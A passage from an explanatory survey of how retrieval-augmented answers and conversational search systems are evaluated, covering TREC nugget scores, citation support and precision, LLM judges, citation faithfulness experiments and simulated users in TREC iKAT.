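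Such averages are reliable enough for choosing between two systems but not for finding which fact a particular answer missed. Pradeep and colleagues call their framework inadequate for that kind of debugging. As a compromise, they had people make the list of facts and software do the matching. With edited lists, the average tau on single topics rose from 0.49 to 0.66. This division of work also makes sense because people need to make the list only once, while the amount of matching grows with every new run.

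Averaging over more topics does not remove errors that favor one type of system over another, and the results from 2026 suggest that automatic lists of facts produce at least one such error.

### Longer questions in 2025

In 2025 the track replaced short queries with 105 narratives, requests of two or three sentences. Writing them by hand would have been too much work, so the organizers used software to turn clusters of related queries into narratives. In one example, the user asks how sports affect society, including athletes' pay, inclusion, culture and business, and how equipment, training and mindset have changed athletes and the popularity of different sports.

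An answer to a request like this can contain many facts about athletes' pay and still ignore most of what the user asked. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a second measure, sub-narrative coverage. Language models split each narrative into at most ten parts, and people checked and edited the parts. The sports narrative has nine, including "Athlete compensation issues". Each nugget belongs to one part, and an answer covers a part if it fully supports at least one of its nuggets.

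Upadhyay and colleagues illustrate this with five nuggets that belong to four parts of the sports narrative. The answer fully supports one of the three vital nuggets, so its vital-strict score is 0.33. It also fully supports a non-vital nugget about sports and community identity, which belongs to another part. It therefore covers two of the four parts, so its sub-narrative coverage is 0.5.

Coverage is an easier test than vital-strict. NIST assessors judged 20 runs by hand on 22 narratives they had selected, and the best run, from RMIT University in Melbourne, scored 0.39 on vital-strict and 0.70 on coverage. Its answers included something relevant to most parts of a request but missed more than half of the facts the assessors considered vital. Vital-strict and coverage correspond roughly to the previous section's deep and broad coverage.

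The organizers compared the assessors' scores with scores produced at three levels of automation. For vital-strict, agreement was weakest when software did everything, including grading the passages that the nuggets came from. It improved when NIST assessors graded the passages, and was best when they also edited the nuggets and software did only the matching. Sub-narrative coverage was less sensitive to the source of the passages and nuggets, and automating only the matching reduced the agreement between its rankings of runs.

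It is also risky to compare published scores from different years. All 20 runs that the assessors matched by hand scored higher when OpenAI's GPT-4.1 matched them to the same edited lists, and the best run went from 0.39 to 0.48. In 2024, GPT-4o had been stricter than the assessors. Whether the software is stricter or more lenient than the assessors therefore depends on the model and its instructions, and perhaps on the type of question.

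### Results from 2026

For 2026 the organizers made the task larger again, with 119 narratives of up to 206 words and answers of up to 1,024 words. According to *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG* (Irankhah, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2026), the collection had about 553 million documents, and the organizers dropped the augmented generation task, so every system had to do its own searching.

The official scores appear in papers from two participating teams. Zendel, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026*, report that NIST evaluated answers to 42 narratives in two batches. For the first 17, people wrote rubrics from intuition, listing what a good answer should contain. For the other 25, assessors wrote nuggets based on documents, and software made a separate list. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol matched answers against all three kinds of list.

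| List | Narratives | Median vital-strict score | Highest vital-strict score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubrics by people | 17 | 0.716 | 0.892 |
| Nuggets by assessors | 25 | 0.488 | 0.729 |
| Nuggets by software | 25 | 0.155 | 0.666 |

The last two rows cover the same narratives and use the same matcher, so the fall in the median from 0.488 to 0.155 must come from the lists of nuggets. A run by Irankhah and colleagues, a team at Yale, scored 0.461 with the assessors' nuggets, close to the median, but 0.077 with the software's, about half the median. They attribute the difference to automatic matching. But if GPT-6.1 Sol did the matching for both lists, as Zendel and colleagues report, the difference must come from the nuggets themselves.

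Longer answers also did better, especially with the software's lists. Zendel and colleagues found that the correlation between length and coverage within each topic, on a scale from −1 to 1, averaged 0.42 for the rubrics and 0.72 for the automatic nuggets. They point out that length is correlated with other features of a system, so this doesn't prove that adding words raises the score. But the formula doesn't penalize length, unlike the 2003 score, which had an allowance of 100 characters per nugget.

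Irankhah and colleagues designed their system with fact counting in mind. It collects claims from the documents, turns each into a sentence of 12 to 28 words, and adds sentences until the answer is close to its length limit. Its answers averaged 996 words. They admit that the method can produce "a list of facts with weak transitions".

NIST assessors also compared answers side by side and chose the better one, and their choices did not always match the nugget scores. The comparisons included two of the RMIT team's runs, one using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the other GLM-5, a model with downloadable weights. In the first batch, the GPT run had the higher vital-strict score, 0.892 against 0.853, but the assessors preferred the GLM run on 13 of the 17 narratives. On a narrative about school safety, the GLM run covered a quarter of the vital items and the GPT run three quarters. Yet the GLM run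 won 13 of its 14 comparisons with other answers, while the GPT run won 6, tied 2 and lost 6.

One possible reason is readability, since the GLM run's sentences averaged 22 words and the GPT run's 35. But Zendel and colleagues found that, across topics, a larger gap in readability didn't go with a stronger preference. The preference also reversed in the second batch, where assessors had to write nuggets before comparing answers. Writing the list may make people pay more attention to facts, but the narratives were also different, and the reversal was not statistically significant.

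A score on a single topic can still reveal a complete failure. On a narrative about the rules for using AI in hiring, the GLM run scored 0 and lost all eight of its comparisons. Its log contained a 922-word draft. The system then asked the model to add a citation to the first sentence, but the model returned only that sentence, and the system accepted it as the final answer. Scores are much less informative at the top of the ranking. The RMIT team found no significant differences among its four best runs on any coverage measure.

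### Questions in place of facts

Some evaluators write their lists as questions instead of statements. The idea goes back at least to *EXAM* (Sander and Dietz, 2021), the multiple-choice test from the previous section. Sander and Dietz wanted to evaluate systems for users who don't yet know what to ask. A system gets a query such as "Darwin's Theory of Evolution" and writes an article without seeing the questions. If a modern language model answers the questions from the article, it may already know the answers, and would then pass with any article or with no article at all.

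RUBRIC, by Naghmeh Farzi and Laura Dietz, uses a language model to write questions that a good response should address and then to grade how well the response answers each one. This needs no exam or human assessor. But the grader has no reference answer to compare with, so it may give a confident but wrong answer as much credit as a right one.

ARGUE, by James Mayfield and colleagues, uses questions and answers that people write. An assessor might ask what African rulers received for captives and list firearms and textiles as accepted answers. ARGUE is for long reports with citations, and it also checks whether the cited documents support each sentence. A later program automates both checks and combines their results into one number.

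| Method | Items on the list | Who writes them | How the answer is checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoNuggetizer | Short statements | Language model, sometimes with human editing | Language model looks for each statement |
| EXAM | Exam questions, hidden from the systems | Set in advance | Question-answering program takes the exam using the text |
| RUBRIC | Questions | Language model | Language model grades how well the text answers each |
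| ARGUE | Questions with accepted answers | Human assessors | People or software look for the answers and check the citations |

A question can be satisfied by a wider range of answers than a statement can. An answer that gives an unexpected but good reason for the rulers' involvement would match none of AutoNuggetizer's statements, but it could satisfy a question that asks for reasons, unless the question came with a set of accepted answers, as in ARGUE. Pradeep and colleagues note that most of the earlier methods, including RUBRIC and ARGUE, were tested mainly on the older task of ranking documents, and that it is unclear whether they work as well for RAG answers. They have checked their own method more thoroughly, by comparing it with NIST assessors who read real submissions.

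### Errors, disputed questions and the choice of vital facts

All these scores measure recall, the share of the expected facts that an answer contains, so false statements don't lower them. If the answer on African rulers had also dated the slave trade to the twentieth century, its vital-strict score would still be 0.5. FActScore, a method for evaluating generated biographies, instead splits the text into facts and calculates the percentage that Wikipedia supports. False statements lower this score but omissions don't, so a biography of one correct sentence would get 100%.

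The list can also contain errors, because its nuggets come from passages that are relevant to the query but may be wrong. If it included a nugget from the 1995 encyclopedia page that lists Pluto as a planet, every answer that correctly gives eight planets would lose points.

Dietz (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, suggests adding nuggets that an answer should avoid, such as a common misconception, and subtracting points when the answer contains them. This helps with mistakes that somebody has predicted, and predicting them is probably easier for an airline's refund rules than for open questions on the web.

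Counting nuggets causes a different problem on disputed questions. The organizers of the 2024 track deliberately included subjective questions, and one topic asks for the scientific evidence for or against the use of yoghurt. A nugget list for that topic might contain claims from both sides, and an answer that repeated them all would get full marks even if it never weighed them or mentioned that they conflict. If most of the passages support one side, most of the nuggets probably will too. Other queries rest on an assumption, such as "why are cancer rates higher on the east coast". An answer arguing that the rates are not higher might be the best one, but it would match hardly any nuggets from passages that offer reasons.

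Most important, the main score depends on someone's judgment of which nuggets are vital. AutoNuggetizer instructs its model to prefer nuggets with "more interesting information", which may not be what a person with a question needs. On the 36 topics with edited lists, the software labeled 66% of its nuggets vital, and the assessors labeled 61% of theirs vital. In 2026, the assessors found no vital nuggets for two of the 25 narratives in the second batch. Those two counted as zero, so no system could average more than 0.92.

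Software is not yet good at predicting people's criteria. *From Cases to Criteria* (2026) compares several ways of generating grading criteria automatically, for tasks beyond search. About 44% of the criteria generated by the best method matched ones that people had written, and they covered about 46% of the human criteria. Judging responses with the generated criteria gave the right result 53% of the time, compared with 75% with the human criteria and 47% with no criteria.

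Dietz would leave the decision to people and let software do only the matching. To avoid anchoring, the expert in her prototype acts before the software does. In her example, an expert reading about avocado farming in Mexico highlights a sentence about criminal groups and types a short note on why it matters. A language model then turns the note into a well-formed question. The expert can see which of the systems' answers would match the question and reword it if the matches look wrong. The expert also decides whether an answer must have the fact or should have it. The language model may not add criteria, partly because a model that writes the list and then judges other models' answers could reward them for resembling its own. Dietz describes the tool but reports no experiment on whether lists made this way rank systems any better.

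## Citation support: checking whether sources back the answer

Nugget scores don't take citations into account. An answer with the right facts gets the same vital-strict score whether it cites good sources, irrelevant pages or nothing. Evaluators therefore score citation support separately, by checking how well each cited source backs the sentence that cites it.

### The "according to" test

The usual test comes from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues at Google, 2021), which defines when a sentence is "attributable to identified sources". An assessor puts "according to this source" in front of the sentence and asks whether an ordinary reader would agree with the resulting statement.

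In one example, a user learns that George Harrison's first solo album was *Wonderwall Music* and asks how old he was when it came out. The system replies, "he was 25 years old". This sentence doesn't name the person or the occasion, so the assessor fills in both from the conversation before checking it against the source. The source is an encyclopedia paragraph that gives Harrison's birth date (February 1943) and the album's release date (November 1968). It doesn't mention his age, but a reader can work it out, so the sentence counts as supported.

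Assessors have to decide how much inference to allow when judging whether a source supports an answer. Rashkin and colleagues imagine a source that lists the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and a system that gives the total length of the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy as 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the reader must know that these films make up the trilogy and assume that all three figures are for the theatrical versions.

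The test doesn't measure whether a sentence is true or its source is reliable, so a sentence that repeats its source's mistake passes, like the answer that said there are nine planets. Rashkin and colleagues wanted other measures to cover truth and source quality.

### Citation recall and citation precision

In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) measured citation support with two scores. Citation recall is the share of an answer's sentences that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the sentence they are attached to. A system could get high recall by citing every page on the web after each sentence, but its precision would be very low. A long answer with a single correct citation would have perfect precision but low recall.

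Recall covers every sentence about the outside world, even one as obvious as "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may not be to another. It excludes only sentences such as a chatbot's remarks about itself and its questions to the user.

A citation that backs only part of a sentence usually doesn't count toward precision, but it does when no single source backs the whole sentence and the cited sources together do. For example, if a sentence says that cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol, and it cites one page for each benefit, both citations count. Without this exception, the score would penalize systems for combining sources.

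Liu and colleagues used these scores to audit four early answer engines in February and March 2023. They sent each engine 1,450 queries, from ordinary Google questions to essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam, and 34 crowd workers graded the answers.

| Answer engine | Citation recall | Citation precision | Perceived usefulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
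| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |
| Average | 51.5% | 74.5% | 4.50 |

The average recall of 51.5% is low largely because YouChat rarely cited anything. The other three average 65%. These figures are now out of date, and the section on audits covers current systems.

Workers found answers less useful when they came from engines with more accurate citations. The correlation between citation precision and perceived usefulness was −0.96. Liu and colleagues think the cause is copying, and engines whose wording was closer to their sources did tend to have higher precision. For example, when asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements from pages about biological evolution. The statements were accurately cited but didn't answer the question.

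The correlation is weak evidence of a general rule because it rests on only four engines, whose usefulness ratings differ by less than 0.3 points. But the workers rated usefulness before they looked at any citations, so their ratings show how the answers appear to someone who hasn't checked them. YouChat had the worst citations and the highest usefulness rating.

### How TREC scores support

TREC's RAG track adopted a graded version of both scores. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, describe the procedure. An assessor reads one sentence of the answer and the passage it cites, and chooses one of three grades:

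- **Full support** (1): the passage backs everything in the sentence.
- **Partial support** (0.5): the passage backs some of it.
- **No support** (0): the passage backs none of it. A sentence without a citation also gets this grade.

Weighted precision is the sum of the grades divided by the number of citations checked. Weighted recall is the same sum divided by the number of sentences. Suppose an answer has three sentences. The first cites a passage that partly supports it (0.5), the second cites one that fully supports it (1), and the third cites nothing. The grades add up to 1.5, so weighted precision is 1.5/2, or 0.75, and weighted recall is 1.5/3, or 0.5.

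The assessors check only the first citation of each sentence, because systems could cite up to 20 passages per sentence, most of them 500 to 1,000 characters long, and NIST could not pay people to read them all. The organizers chose to cover more topics rather than judge every citation on a few. They kept the first-citation rule in 2025.

Thakur and colleagues write that precision penalizes overcitation, but when assessors read only the first citation, a system can follow one good citation with 19 irrelevant ones and lose no precision. This rule can also lower the scores of sentences that combine sources. The sentence about cycling would get full marks on both of Liu and colleagues' scores but 0.5 in TREC, because its first citation covers only one of the two benefits.

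It also means that the two scores differ only when some sentences have no citation. A system can then raise one score by lowering the other:

| Version of the three-sentence answer | Weighted precision | Weighted recall |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Without the citation that gives partial support | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| With a partly supporting citation added to the third sentence | 0.67 | 0.67 |

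A system that cites only when the match is certain does well on precision, but it has lower recall than one that always cites something. In 2024, one run had a weighted precision of 0.698 and a weighted recall of 0.445, which suggests that about a third of its sentences had no citation. Another run scored 0.681 on both. The second run is much better for a reader who wants to check the answer, despite its slightly lower precision.

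A system can also raise both scores by writing less or by staying close to its sources. The run with the best support in 2024 averaged fewer than five sentences per answer. In 2025, Upadhyay and colleagues published assessors' scores for support on 17 narratives and for vital facts on 22. Twenty runs have both kinds of score.

| Run | Weighted precision | Vital-strict score |
|---|---|---|
| no-llm-refined | 0.84 | 0.06 |
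| IDACCS-hybrid-gpt4-1 | 0.79 | 0.19 |
| LAS-agentic-RAG-agent | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Kun-Third (RMIT) | 0.36 | 0.39 |

Judging by its name, the first run used no language model to write its answers, and a passage almost always supports text copied directly from it. The RMIT run scored highest on vital facts, but its citations earned just over a third of the possible credit. No run with a weighted precision above 0.5 had a vital-strict score above 0.21. Some runs scored poorly on both measures, so poor citation support doesn't indicate a thorough answer.

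### How well language models judge support

Checking support takes even more reading than matching nuggets, so TREC also tested an LLM judge. In 2024, NIST assessors and GPT-4o each graded the same 10,907 pairs of a sentence and its cited passage. The assessors worked from scratch on 22 topics, while on the other 14 they saw GPT-4o's grade first and could change it.

When the assessors worked from scratch, they gave the same grade as GPT-4o for 56% of the pairs, but they would have matched about 34% of the time if both had assigned grades at random, each in the same proportions as before. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. Here it is (0.56 − 0.34) / (1 − 0.34), or about 0.33, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

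GPT-4o graded more leniently than the assessors. It marked 18% of these pairs as having no support, while the assessors marked 35% that way. In many of the disagreements, GPT-4o gave a grade of partial support and the assessors gave a grade of no support.

When the assessors saw GPT-4o's grade first, their agreement with it rose to 72%. Some of that rise may be due to anchoring, as with the edited nugget lists. Human and GPT-4o rankings of the 45 runs agreed more closely than the individual grades did, with a Kendall's tau above 0.79 for both scores, whether or not the assessors saw GPT-4o's grade first.

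Assessors make mistakes too. Thakur and colleagues had another person regrade 537 of the pairs on which GPT-4o and the assessors had disagreed. For the topics graded from scratch, this person sided with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the assessor 31% of the time, and otherwise chose the grade neither had given. In one case, the assessor had marked "no support" for a claim that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated, although the cited passage gives both ages. In other cases, assessors seem to have relied on what they already knew and accepted passages that lacked the claim. GPT-4o typically erred by overlooking the end of a sentence or giving partial credit to a passage on a similar theme. Because one person made these judgments, on pairs chosen because they were disputed, they don't show that GPT-4o is the better grader overall, but they do show that the assessors' grades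 are a shaky standard to measure it against.

In 2025 the judge was GPT-OSS 120B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights. It ranked the runs much as the assessors did, but it gave almost all of them higher scores, and some gained far more than others, which can change the ranking. One run went from 0.49 to 0.80 on weighted precision, and from 17th place to 6th by weighted recall, while another gained only 0.04.

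Most benchmarks for longer research reports check their LLM judge less directly, by comparing its scores with experts' overall preferences between reports. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, studied one such benchmark for scientific questions, which scores reports by averaging citation recall, citation precision and two measures of content. The scores agreed with the experts' preferences 51.6% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other only 55.0% of the time. Hwang and colleagues conclude that overall preferences are good enough for comparing whole systems, but that testing a single measure, such as citation precision, requires experts to grade reports on that measure.

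Some LLM judges, unlike those at TREC, are stricter than people. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tests clinical answers that back each claim with a word-for-word quotation. Two annotators graded 70 claim-quotation pairs. They agreed with the LLM judge on 91% and 89% of the pairs, about as often as they agreed with each other. Whenever an annotator and the judge differed, the judge had given the lower grade. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), three LLM judges agreed with people on 80% to 95% of claims, depending on the judge and the annotator. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that one annotator had accepted, apparently because it applied a rule against overstatement more strictly.

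The quotations may explain part of the high agreement in the clinical study. TREC's assessors missed support in the middle of long passages, and a quotation saves the grader from searching for it. But the sample is small, and the researchers picked it to contain fixed numbers of each grade the judge gave.

### Checkers built for the purpose

Specialized models can also check citations. *VerifAI* (Košprdić, Ljajić and colleagues, 2026) describes a biomedical search engine that checks its own answers. It retrieves abstracts of medical papers, and a small language model uses them to write an answer with citations. The software then splits the answer into single claims and passes each one, with its cited abstract, to a model trained to decide whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or is unrelated to it. This checking model did better than GPT-4 on HealthVer, a benchmark of health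 claims, though GPT-4 is now several generations old.

TREC grades support for a whole sentence at a time and has no separate grade for contradiction. Air Canada's chatbot linked its refund advice to a page that contradicted it, and under TREC's rules that link could score the same 0 as a link to the airline's baggage rules. Only a checker that recognizes contradiction would identify the refund link as the more serious error. If an answer engine uses such a checker to filter its citations and evaluators then grade them with a similar model, the scores become circular, a problem covered in the section on language models as judges.

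### Support, truth, reliability and use

Support is one of four properties that people often fail to distinguish when they call a citation good. The table shows how an answer about George Harrison's age could fail on each.

| Property | What the evaluator asks | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Support | Does the source back the sentence? | The answer correctly gives 25 but cites a page about the Beatles' last concert |
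| Truth | Is the sentence correct? | The answer gives 26 because the cited page has the wrong birth year |
| Reliability | Is this a good source for the question? | The answer gives 25 and cites an anonymous fan page that happens to be right |
| Use | Did the model get the sentence from the source? | The model knew the age from its training and added an encyclopedia page that agrees |

Citation recall and precision measure only whether sources support the answer. To assess reliability, the evaluator has to judge sources against the question, since a personal blog may be fine for a recipe but a poor choice for a drug dose. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) sent 11,200 questions from online expert communities to ten models with web search, and collected 761,495 citations whose pages they could retrieve. GPT-4o mini graded how faithfully each sentence reflected its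 source, and classified the question's field and the type of source. The researchers then used a table checked by specialists to determine how suitable that type of source was for that field. On samples of 200, GPT-4o mini's labels matched the majority view of three annotators with a kappa of 0.79 to 0.88.

About 31% of the citations failed on fidelity and 27% on suitability. The published breakdown implies that about 6.6% failed on both, compared with the 8.3% expected if the two kinds of failure were unrelated, so a citation that fails one test is, if anything, slightly less likely to fail the other. A check on support alone therefore misses most of the unsuitable sources. GPT-5 mostly chose suitable sources but often misreported them, while Claude Haiku reported its sources accurately but drew more on blogs.

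### Whether the model used the source

The last property, use, is the hardest to test because the finished text doesn't show how the model produced the sentence. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful if the source was among the retrieved documents, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. A citation can meet the first two conditions and fail the third. For example, a model asked for the capital of Germany may produce "Berlin" from its training and then cite a retrieved page that agrees. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization.

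The term "faithfulness" can mislead because many evaluation tools use it to mean support. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026), an entry in a contest on scientific questions, reports a citation faithfulness of 0.417 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which generally led on the contest's own scores. The paper interprets this as a sign that the model relied little on the documents it cited. But the score comes from comparing texts, so it indicates weak support and can't establish what the model relied on.

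A reader checking that Berlin is Germany's capital needs a reliable source that supports the answer, and can ignore how the model produced it. Whether the model used the source matters more to the people who maintain the source. If an airline corrects its refund page, a chatbot's answer will change only if the chatbot gets its answer from that page.

Wallat and colleagues tested whether a model uses the passages it cites by altering its source documents. Command R+, which Cohere trained to write answers with citations, answered questions from five Wikipedia passages. The researchers then added a short phrase that the model had given a citation for, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of a different passage and ran the question again. The phrase alone doesn't help answer the question, so a model that cites passages for their content should ignore it. When the original statement reappeared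 in the new answer, the model cited the altered passage 12% of the time if the passage was random, 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% if the model had already cited it for something else.

The 57% is how often this model followed planted words, not the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful. Wallat and colleagues admit that their test assumes the planted words change nothing else in how the model works, and that they tried only one model.

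Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a control. They ran each question with and without the planted words and subtracted the second citation rate from the first. The control mattered for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. If any citation of the altered passage counted, the rate was 79% to 90% with the planted words and 100% without them, so the high rate was not evidence that the planted words caused the citations.

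The effect persisted for relevant passages that the model had not cited, but it was much smaller than 57%. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, followed the planted words in 9% to 15% of cases on three sets of questions about Wikipedia passages, and in 3% on a set that used other web text. In one case it correctly said that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. When Khan and Bhuyan added four words of that answer to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary, although the Ledger article was still there.

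Part of the gap between the two studies exists because Khan and Bhuyan included cases where the original statement didn't reappear. Excluding those cases would raise a 14% rate to at most about 23%, so the rest of the gap must come from other differences, such as the model and the way it marks citations.

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other groups had built from the same model by rewarding it for correct final answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one did slightly worse. The study would probably have missed a change smaller than about seven percentage points, and it gave the agents fixed passages instead of letting them search as they normally would. Still, the result is to be expected, because the reward did not depend on which passage the agent cited.

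Both studies treat a citation that follows the planted words as a sign that the model never used the original source. But Khan and Bhuyan point out that once the words are in the cartoon summary, that passage contains part of the answer, so a model told to answer only from the passages could legitimately cite it. They did not check the cases by hand to see how often each explanation applies.

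## Evaluating a whole conversation

Nugget and citation scores grade one answer to one question. In a conversation, each reply also affects what the user asks next.

### What makes a search system conversational

The idea is older than the web. In 1974 the database researcher Edgar Codd imagined a system that, when someone asked for "Houston parts", would check whether they meant parts from Houston suppliers or parts for Houston projects. Radlinski and Craswell (2017), in *A Theoretical Framework for Conversational Search*, proposed five properties that together could measure how conversational a search system is:

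- **User revealment.** The user tells the system what they need, and the system helps them put it into words.
- **System revealment.** The system shows what it has understood, what it can do and what options exist.
- **Mixed initiative.** Either side can lead the conversation.
- **Memory.** The system keeps track of the conversation and of the user's need.
- **Set retrieval.** The system can work with a group of results and explain it, for example by comparing several hotels.

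A search engine that treats "Hillary Clinton" and then "Hillary Clinton state secretary" as two unrelated queries has no memory in this sense. Radlinski and Craswell also described a theoretical system with all five properties and the actions its agent could take. They supported the design by analysis and did not test it on users.

*A Conceptual Framework for Conversational Search and Recommendation* (Azzopardi, Dubiel and colleagues, 2018) gives a more detailed list of actions for both sides, with planning a holiday as its main example.

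| Purpose | What the user can do | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| Settle what the user needs | State, change, narrow or widen the request | Ask about budget or dates, or clarify an unclear reply |
| Look at the options | Ask for a list, a summary, a comparison or something similar | Provide these |
| Move through the options | Go back, hear one again, ask for more, save one | Remember the user's place and what they saved |
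| Change direction | Interrupt | Recommend an option, or suggest a different request |
| Check understanding | Ask what the agent thinks they want, or why it suggested something | Report its understanding and give its reasons |

In this account, the agent keeps a record of the user's current need as the conversation develops. It also keeps earlier versions, in case the user wants to return to one, and can create alternatives, such as the same holiday in Spain instead of Italy.

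Nearly every action the agent takes has a drawback. If the user wants to travel "on the 4th", the agent can assume the next 4th or ask which month they mean. Asking about every detail like this slows the conversation down, but assuming too much can lead to a search for the wrong trip. The agent must also decide when to stop asking questions and show some options, since describing the kinds of museum in Nice may take less time than asking about the user's taste in art. A score for the whole conversation therefore has to count both the time and effort a question takes from the user and how much it improves the rest of the conversation.

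### When a conversation beats a list of results

Much of the advice on evaluating whole conversations comes from expert discussion. *Dagstuhl Seminar 19461 on Conversational Search* (Anand, Cavedon and colleagues, 2020) reports on a 2019 meeting of 44 researchers at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science center in Germany. The group that discussed scenarios thought conversation becomes more useful as a task gets more complex and exploratory, and suggested it for people who are driving, cooking or repairing a machine. It thought conversation less suitable for simple needs and very social situations, and excluded highly ambiguous ones. The last exclusion is odd, since the usual argument for clarifying questions is that they resolve ambiguity.

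A later Dagstuhl workshop gives an example of a task that suits conversational search. Somebody needs a washing machine for a family of five and wants it to be "somewhat efficient". An online shop offers filters for capacity and energy use, but the buyer doesn't know which values to choose. A conversational system could suggest machines that hold at least 8 kilograms, then ask whether the buyer would accept more noise for better rinsing, a trade-off the buyer may not have known about. An expert who already knows which machine they want would probably find the same conversation a nuisance.

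Bauer, Chen and colleagues (2025), who give this example in *Manifesto from Dagstuhl Perspectives Workshop 24352*, expect novices to benefit most. But they also cite a 2021 thesis by Anne Frederix that only partly fits this expectation. In it, people who like to compare every option felt better guided by a conversational tool than by a simple filter, but novices did not. *A Survey of Conversational Search* (2024) describes the benefit for complex needs as potential and says that researchers should evaluate it with users in realistic settings.

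### Why recorded conversations are hard to reuse

The more a new system differs from the one in a recorded conversation, the less of the recording can be used to evaluate it. Suppose a recorded user wants help finding a university for a master's degree. The original system asks whether they want to stay in computer science, and the user replies, "Yes, I want to continue to study computer science". The new system has stored from an earlier conversation that the user has a computer science degree, so it skips the question and recommends three suitable programs. This may well be the better reply, but the user's next recorded turn answers a question the new system never asked. The evaluator can't know what the user would have said about the three programs, so any score for the rest of the conversation means little.

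The evaluation group at the 2019 seminar doubted that anyone would build a reusable test collection for whole conversations, but thought collections could still test a system's components. Bauer and colleagues still list as an open question whether interactions recorded with one system can be used to evaluate another. For now, evaluators fix the conversation in advance, simulate the user with software, or recruit real users.

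### Fixed conversations

TREC's Conversational Assistance Track (CAsT) began in 2019, and the Interactive Knowledge Assistance Track (iKAT) replaced it in 2023. In their standard tasks, the organizers write the conversations beforehand. *IRLab@iKAT24* (2024), a participant's paper, reports that at each turn a system receives the user's new message, the user's earlier messages and the organizers' reference responses to them. The system does not receive its own earlier replies.

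When every system answers the same question after the same history, assessors can pool and judge passages as they do for ordinary search. But this tests each reply separately. If a system misunderstands the second turn, it starts the third as if it had answered correctly, so a mistake that would ruin a real conversation lowers its score on only one turn.

iKAT also tests personalization. Each invented user comes with a list of statements such as "I want to increase my protein intake", and the same question can have different answers for different users. Aliannejadi, Lupart and colleagues (2026), in *TREC iKAT 2025*, give the example of three people who each ask which alternative to cow's milk they should try. A vegan could have soy, almond or oat milk, but a woman with diabetes and a nut allergy should get soy.

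The 2025 collection had 17 conversations with 188 turns in total. The conversations involved nine invented users, most of whom appeared twice, and facts from a user's first conversation became relevant in the second. NIST assessors judged passages for 116 turns. They left out turns where the model response was a clarifying question, such as "Do you have any dietary requirements?", because no passage answers such a question. The passage scores therefore don't measure whether a system asks good questions.

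CAsT had tried to include such questions. According to NIST, its fourth year added clarifications and suggestions, so a topic could have several paths. This makes the test more realistic, but somebody has to write and judge each path, and a new system can still say something that fits none of them.

Penha and Hauff (2020), in *Challenges in the Evaluation of Conversational Search Systems*, doubted that the findings of such simplified tests could be trusted. They objected, for example, to tests that give the system a set of possible responses to rank, because a real system has to find a response among perhaps millions or recognize that no suitable one exists.

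### Simulated users

A user simulator is a program that plays the user, so the next message can respond to what the system actually said. Researchers have used simulation to test search since the 1960s, but only language models made it practical for open conversation. iKAT introduced an interactive task with a simulator in 2025. It worked as follows:

1. The organizers turned each prewritten conversation into a sequence of five short questions. One question in a conversation about making good coffee was "what is the impact of roasting on coffee taste?"
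2. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 received the current question, the user's profile and the conversation so far, and wrote several possible messages. The software sent the one closest in meaning to the question.
3. After the system replied, a language model graded from 0 to 5 how well the reply answered the question.
4. If the grade was above 3, the simulator moved on to the next question. Otherwise it gave feedback and rephrased its request, up to three times, before moving on.
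5. After the last question, it said goodbye.

The simulated user can respond to a recommendation or a clarifying question, and all systems still get the same topics in the same order. But the simulated user can't develop new interests. A real person might ask about something surprising in a good answer, while this simulator returns to its list.

Participants submitted 16 runs, and the organizers added seven of their own. Chang, Shih and colleagues (2025), one of the teams, point out in *CFDA & CLIP at TREC iKAT 2025* that talking to a user in real time made speed and robustness, which offline tests don't measure, as important as accuracy.

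NIST assessors then read the conversations and rated the system's engagement, relevance and overall quality from 1 to 5 for each of the simulator's questions. For the whole dialogue, they rated its use of initiative, personalization, flow of information, trustworthiness and user satisfaction. A system's score is the harmonic mean of its overall quality and its user satisfaction, both weighted by how confident the assessors were. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower number than an ordinary average is. A system with 4 for quality and 2 for satisfaction gets 2.67 instead of 3, so good individual replies can't fully make up for a poor conversation.

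Many teams built systems that often asked for clarification or suggested follow-up topics, and *User Simulation in Practice* (Gohsen, Abbasiantaeb and colleagues, 2025) reports that such systems had an advantage. This is weak evidence that people like to be asked questions, because the simulated user usually answered them and had no reason to leave, and the assessors gave a separate rating for initiative, which rewarded asking.

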